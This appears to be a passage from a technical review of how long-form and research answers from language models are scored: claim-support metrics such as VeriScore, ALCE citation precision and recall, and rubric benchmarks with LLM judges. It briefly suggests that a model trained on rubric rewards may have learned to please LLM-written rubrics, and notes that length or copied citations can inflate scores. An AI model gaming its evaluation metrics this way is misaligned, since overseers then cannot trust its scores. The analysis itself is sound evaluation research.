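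| Three trivial facts | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Short and accurate | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Long and partly unsupported | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The trivial answer now scores badly, but the long answer with nine unsupported claims beats the short one with none. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers. On ELI5, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 62.9 and a later version 42.8, a drop they attribute to shorter answers. The recall measure also doesn't check whether an answer covers what the question requires, because any 21 supported claims are enough for full recall. And since K depends on which models are tested, adding wordier models can lower the other models' scores.

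Jiang and colleagues instead filter the claims before checking them. Their program drops any claim that another selected claim already implies, and gives each remaining claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

weight = −log p(claim | obvious facts about the subject)

A claim that is already certain, such as that a politician is a person, has a weight of 0, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. The program keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight. This makes it harder to raise a score by repeating claims. However, a surprising fact about how jellyfish reproduce would still count in an answer about their nerves unless the user adds a check for relevance.

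#### Claims that a search cannot settle

VeriScore also differs from FActScore by ignoring opinions, advice and fictional stories. It looks up the remaining claims with Google. In 93% of comparisons, annotators preferred its lists of claims to those of SAFE, an earlier method that extracts everything. When three people checked the same 50 claims against search results, all three agreed on 82% of them (kappa 0.73).

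For a larger set of 320 claims, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so about 94% of the "unsupported" claims in this sample were unsettled.

This is a serious problem for explanations. One claim in the study is that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but it is much harder to confirm that the victory strengthened the reputation. Answers to "why" questions contain many such claims. VeriScore is therefore better at checking the names and dates in an explanation than whether the explanation is right.

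It is also slow. Extracting the claims from 400 answers took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version, but the original is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5.

### Citation precision and recall in ALCE

VeriScore searches for its own evidence, but when an answer cites sources, a program can check those instead. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark for this purpose. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, including ASQA and ELI5. Systems must cite 100-word passages. A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then checks each sentence against its cited passages.

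Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts as useful only if its sentence is fully supported and the citation is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- the passage does not support the sentence by itself;
- the other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

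Suppose an answer has four sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Support | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A supports it | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | B, C | B and C support it only together | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | D, E | D supports it alone, E does not | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | None | None | – |

Citation recall is 3/4, because three of the four sentences have full support. Citation precision is 4/5, because four of the five citations are useful.

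The automatic verdicts agreed with human ones fairly well for recall (kappa 0.70) and less well for precision (0.53), partly because of how ALCE treats partial support. If passage E supports half of sentence 3, a reader may find it helpful, but ALCE counts it as irrelevant because D is enough. Changing the definition of precision can greatly change models' scores and rankings. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored seven models with ALCE's precision and with a revised version. Under the revision, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 39.5 to 72.3 and from last place to fourth, while a small Llama 2 model fell from first to sixth.

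For correctness on ELI5, Gao and colleagues had InstructGPT draw three claims from each reference answer, and measured how many of them appear in a system's answer. These are some of the ELI5 results from 2023:

| System | Claims covered | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 12.0 | 51.1 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 11.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added later | 18.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
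| GPT-4, 5 passages | 14.2 | 44.0 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 18.3 | 48.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, 5 passages | 12.8 | 38.3 | 37.9 |

ChatGPT covered the most claims when it answered from memory, but its citations were then very poor because a program had to find matching passages afterwards. The low coverage figures measure how many of three claims from one Reddit answer appeared in each response, so they don't mean that over 80% of the response was wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the three claims may not cover every good way to answer the question.

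In the second row, a program chose the answer with the highest citation recall, so the same score was used to select the answers and to evaluate them. Human checks suggest that most of the improvement on ELI5 was real, with a gain of 9 points by human judgment and 10 by ALCE. On ASQA, the gain was 5 points by human judgment and 9 by ALCE.

A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieves and citing it, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. ALCE therefore also reports fluency and correctness.

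### The difference between supported and true

FActScore, VeriScore and ALCE all measure whether sources support an answer's claims, which can be false even when supported. ALCE's passages for ELI5 come from a filtered collection of web pages, so a perfect citation score means only that some web page backs up each sentence.

A source can support a false claim. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had brought its director "various" awards for a debut, while a table showed that he had won only one. A program that found the statement about "various" awards would accept the error. A true claim can also lack support. Annotators marked Perplexity's claim that an actor had donated to charities as unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. The lack of a mention is a good reason to doubt a claim about a major film role, but a weak reason to doubt one about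 a donation.

The presence of a citation is an even weaker sign of accuracy. In the same study, Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it didn't.

### Rubrics drawn from survey articles

Checking claims and citations can show what is wrong with an answer, but a rubric is better suited to finding what is missing. Experts care about this, and often gave completeness as a reason for their choices in Xu and colleagues' study. Writing a rubric for every question is slow, though. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, drew theirs from survey articles, in which researchers summarize what is known about a topic. They used GPT-4.1 mini for most of the work:

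1. They collected about 54,000 survey articles from leading journals and conferences.
2. The model wrote questions and reference answers from sections of these articles. Filters removed questions that made no sense without the article or that experts would probably answer very differently.
3. The model wrote one list of rubric items from the question and reference answer, and another from the question alone.
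4. It merged the lists, removed duplicates and ranked the items by importance. The researchers kept up to eight, after dropping any that named a paper they could not find on Google Scholar.

The resulting dataset has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and about 160,000 rubric items. One question is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data affects its numerical reasoning when the prompt contains only a few examples. The rubric items for this question include whether the answer gives examples of experiments and whether it mentions a finding from a particular 2022 paper.

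To score an answer, GPT-4.1 mini rates how well it covers each item, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely):

coverage = sum of the ratings / (4 × number of items)

Ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 0 give 10/16, or 62.5%.

#### What the experts thought

Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, rated samples from eight of the 75 fields. About half worked on NLP. They judged that 96% of the questions were at least "slightly likely" to reflect what a researcher would want to know, though few were "very likely" to. They thought 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in the answer, but that leaving out an item would make the answer worse only 69% to 74% of the time, depending on how the list was made. Coverage gives the same weight to items that could be left out without making the answer worse.

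The experts also rated how well answers covered the items. Their ratings correlated at 0.63 with GPT-4.1 mini's, and the averages differed by only 0.11 on the five-point scale. However, the model rated 26.0% of items as completely covered, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

#### Scores from 2025

Of 18 systems, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had the highest coverage, at 75.3%. The model rated it as fully covering only 11% of the items that ask for a particular citation and 48% of those about limitations. Experts would probably have given lower figures, since the model gave full marks so freely. The low citation figure is less serious than it looks, because an answer may cite a different paper that is just as good.

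Yifei and colleagues asked for answers of about 250 words because longer answers tend to score higher on coverage, as they do on any measure of recall. When they removed the limit for a sample of questions, Sonar Deep Research's average answer grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%.

#### Newer scores

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do research on the web, using rubric scores as rewards. They tested it on 776 of ResearchQA's questions and on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark whose rubrics experts wrote:

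| System | ResearchQA | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.Credit | 79.8 | 50.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.2 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.0 | 50.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73.2 | 56.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 72.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 68.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 48.1 | 33.0 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the judge and the set of questions are different. The order of the systems changes a lot between the table's two columns. Gemini Deep Research has the lowest score on ResearchQA apart from the untrained model, but the highest on ResearchRubrics.

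Dr.Credit improved greatly on both, so it clearly learned something useful. But it leads only on ResearchQA, and is about eight points behind Kimi K3 on the rubrics written by experts. Training on rubric scores may have taught it to write the kind of answer that a rubric written by a language model rewards. It may also be better suited to academic questions. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

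### Giving some items more weight

ResearchQA weights all its items equally, but many rubrics don't. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 yes-or-no items, with weights from 1 for a useful extra to 3 for a central finding. The score is

coverage = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

where the mark is 1 if the answer satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the question is why onions make people cry, and the rubric has three items:

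| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas from the onion irritates the eyes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cutting breaks cells, which lets an enzyme produce the gas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chilling the onion first helps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

With equal weights, A and B would tie at 2/3. A scores higher because explaining where the gas comes from carries more weight than adding a kitchen tip.

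Now suppose answer C also claims that the gas causes permanent blindness. C still gets a perfect score because no rubric item covers that mistake. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, allows weights from −10 to 10, so a rubric can deduct marks. A penalty of 3 would reduce C's score to 3/6, but only if someone had anticipated the mistake.

### Whether the parts add up

Adding up marks assumes that the quality of an answer is the sum of its parts. The evidence suggests that scoring the parts helps but misses some of what makes an answer good. In ResearchQA, GPT-4.1 mini matched experts' preferences 71% of the time when it only compared two answers, and 74% when the researchers added its coverage ratings. Experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, so the ratings closed about a quarter of the gap between the model and the experts.

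Systems with nearly equal coverage can also receive very different ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 68.8% of the items without search and 68.5% with Google's search, but the ratings from the same paper's tournament imply that the version without search would beat the other in 84% of comparisons. The tournament combined coverage with a direct comparison by a language model, so the direct comparison must explain most of the difference in ratings. That difference may reflect clarity or organization, which the rubrics don't measure, or just style.

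*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a case in which the rubric clearly favoured one report and all three language-model judges chose the other. The paper counts this as a failure by the judges. That is reasonable if the rubric covers everything important, but the disagreement could also mean that the rubric is missing something.

Scoring answers on general qualities gives similar results. Jahan and colleagues used a weighted sum of nine scores, which matched people's preferences only about 70% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o did. Factuality, which they measured with VeriScore, had less weight than coherence or completeness. People may have cared less about facts than about those qualities, but VeriScore may also have measured the accuracy of explanations poorly.

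Fixed weights also can't represent how one part of an answer affects another. If the central claim is false, several accurate details don't make up for it and may even make the answer more convincing.

### Whether the list is complete

A rubric can only cover what its author thought of. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A rubric would catch the omission only if it had an item about it. Different authors also choose different items, as two annotators did when they wrote separate lists for ScholarQABench.

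*Rubricon* (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by having a language model write an answer that satisfies every item. A reviewer then lists what the answer still lacks, and a model turns the valid omissions into new items. In the onion example, if an answer that never mentions tears got a perfect score, the rubric would need an item on how irritation leads to crying.

This test can find missing items, but it can also add unnecessary ones, because a reviewer can nearly always think of something else to include. *Rubricon* therefore tells the model to reject omissions that matter only to one way of answering. This is especially important for explanations, because two explanations can both be complete without covering the same points. A longer rubric is less likely to miss something important, but more likely to penalize a good answer that takes a different approach.

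### Whether a model can mark the items

Language models usually agree with experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between two experts. *LexRubric* (2026) found almost the same agreement on legal questions, with Qwen3.6-27B matching experts on 79% of items (kappa 0.59). *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, but on reasoning tasks, and two of the paper's authors did the human marking.

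Agreement of about 80% is good enough for comparing systems but not for grading a single answer. Suppose a model marks 20% of items wrongly, at random and equally often in both directions. With eight items of equal weight, one answer's score will typically be off by about 16 points, but the average over 1,000 questions will be off by only about half a point. As with ROUGE, averaging reduces only random errors, not a consistent leniency towards one system's style.

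In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026), a language model graded students' short answers to science questions. It agreed well with experts when it chose between two grades, but less well as the number of grades increased. This is an argument for yes-or-no items over ResearchQA's five-point scale, although yes-or-no items can't give partial credit.

Models also disagree with each other. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), six models marked the same items for medical answers, and the average pairwise kappa was only 0.44. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.999 for these judgments and attributes the difference to an uneven mix of marks. That explanation is hard to accept because alpha corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

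*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubrics that had been clarified without using human marks as a guide. With the clearer wording, the models agreed more with each other but no more with people. Clearer wording can lead every model to the same interpretation of an item without making it the one experts would choose, so researchers still need to compare a sample of the models' marks with those of experts.
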